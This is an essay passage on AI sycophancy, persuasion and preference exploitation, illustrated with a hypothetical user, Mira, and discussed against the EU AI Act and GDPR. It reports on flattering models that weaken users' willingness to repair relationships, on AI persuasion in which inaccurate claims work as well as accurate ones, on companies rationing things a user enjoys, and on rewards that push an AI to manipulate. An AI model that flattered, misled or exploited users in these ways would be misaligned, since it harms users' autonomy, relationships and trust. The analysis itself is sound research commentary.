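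People seem to reward flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers higher. If Mira quarrelled with her friend, an AI that learned from her ratings could please her by taking her side, and she could lose the friendship as a result.

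### How far persuasion goes

An AI could also change Mira's mind by arguing with her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human experts tried to change British people's views on policy in typed conversations. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

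The AI also led people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. So a single conversation can get Mira to do something today without changing her much. An AI that talks to her every day might do more, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work.

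The AI's advantage doesn't seem to depend on understanding anyone deeply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

Tailoring arguments to the person made them only slightly more persuasive in earlier experiments with 76,977 people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave language models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on personal details such as age and party. This made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, while telling them to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling them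 to be persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit in online debates, where GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when it had basic personal details about the person it was debating.

None of these experiments told the AI what rewards each person, which could be far more useful for persuasion than demographic facts. For example, knowing that Mira can't bear to let a friend down could help someone get her to sign up for something, while knowing that she is 34 and votes Green may help little in an argument with her about housing policy. The experiments also didn't measure whether people came to enjoy different things. The fear that an AI could change someone's tastes over months is based on simulations and on reasoning about incentives.

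### Exploiting a map without changing the person

Someone who holds the map can profit from Mira's tastes without changing them. One way is to ration something she enjoys, using response deprivation. If a company runs Mira's calendar and knows that she would choose to spend five hours a week with her friend, it could allow her two and offer the rest with a premium subscription. She would then be willing to pay for time she used to have for free.

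The map would also reveal much that Mira never chose to tell anyone. Two months of joyless evenings might point to depression or a new medicine. Other entries could show that she is lonely on Sundays, or whose approval she craves. She may object to this even if nobody misuses the information. Turchin and Denkenberger note in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* that people may prefer not to have their values extracted at all. If Mira has that preference, an AI that respects her values would have to honour it before trying to learn the others.

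The EU AI Act covers some of these uses. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble states that harm can build up over time, but Mira would still struggle to show that a gradual drift from her friend to her phone involved a manipulative technique and significant harm. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and ordinary loneliness may not count.

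The Act's rules on emotion recognition would mostly not cover an AI like Mira's. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and regulates them elsewhere. But it defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, so an AI that works out from Mira's calendar and messages that she is lonely falls outside the definition.

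Data protection law applies more broadly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their preferences, interests and behaviour. A company that kept a map of Mira's reward sources would therefore need a legal basis for it and couldn't freely reuse it for a new purpose. Mira could ask to see the data and could make the company stop using it for direct marketing. Information about health, religion, politics and sex life has extra protection, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover facts that others could deduce indirectly.

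The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, which choosing tonight's entertainment probably doesn't. These laws limit what a company may do with the map, but they don't remove the incentive to shift Mira's tastes. That incentive depends on what the designers reward the AI for. A company that earns money from the time she spends watching would have it even if it handled her data lawfully.

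### When influence would help

A rule against all influence would also prevent some of the most useful things the AI could do for Mira. If it records wanting and liking separately, for example, it can detect when she keeps reaching for her phone without enjoying it. She may not have noticed this herself, and nobody else is in a position to. Sotala wanted value learners to predict how people's values will change, partly so that an AI could warn people when they are about to do something they would predictably regret later. He also hoped that an AI could help people grow morally by drawing their attention to situations they might not otherwise have considered.

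There is some evidence that people want this kind of help and benefit from it. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) let people limit their future screen time, which substantially reduced their phone use. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Persuasion can help too. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

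The AI could start by showing Mira the record of her evenings when she isn't holding the phone, and asking whether she wants to do anything about it. If she does, it could offer a limit on her phone use that she can lift with a day's notice. That way, both her decision to set the limit and her later wish to use the phone count. Its designers should not score the AI on whether she accepts the limit or how happy she says she is with it, because that would reward the AI for persuading her to accept it and say she is happy. After a month, it could switch the limit off and let her decide again. If she says she enjoys the phone after all, the AI can show her the record once more and then leave her alone.
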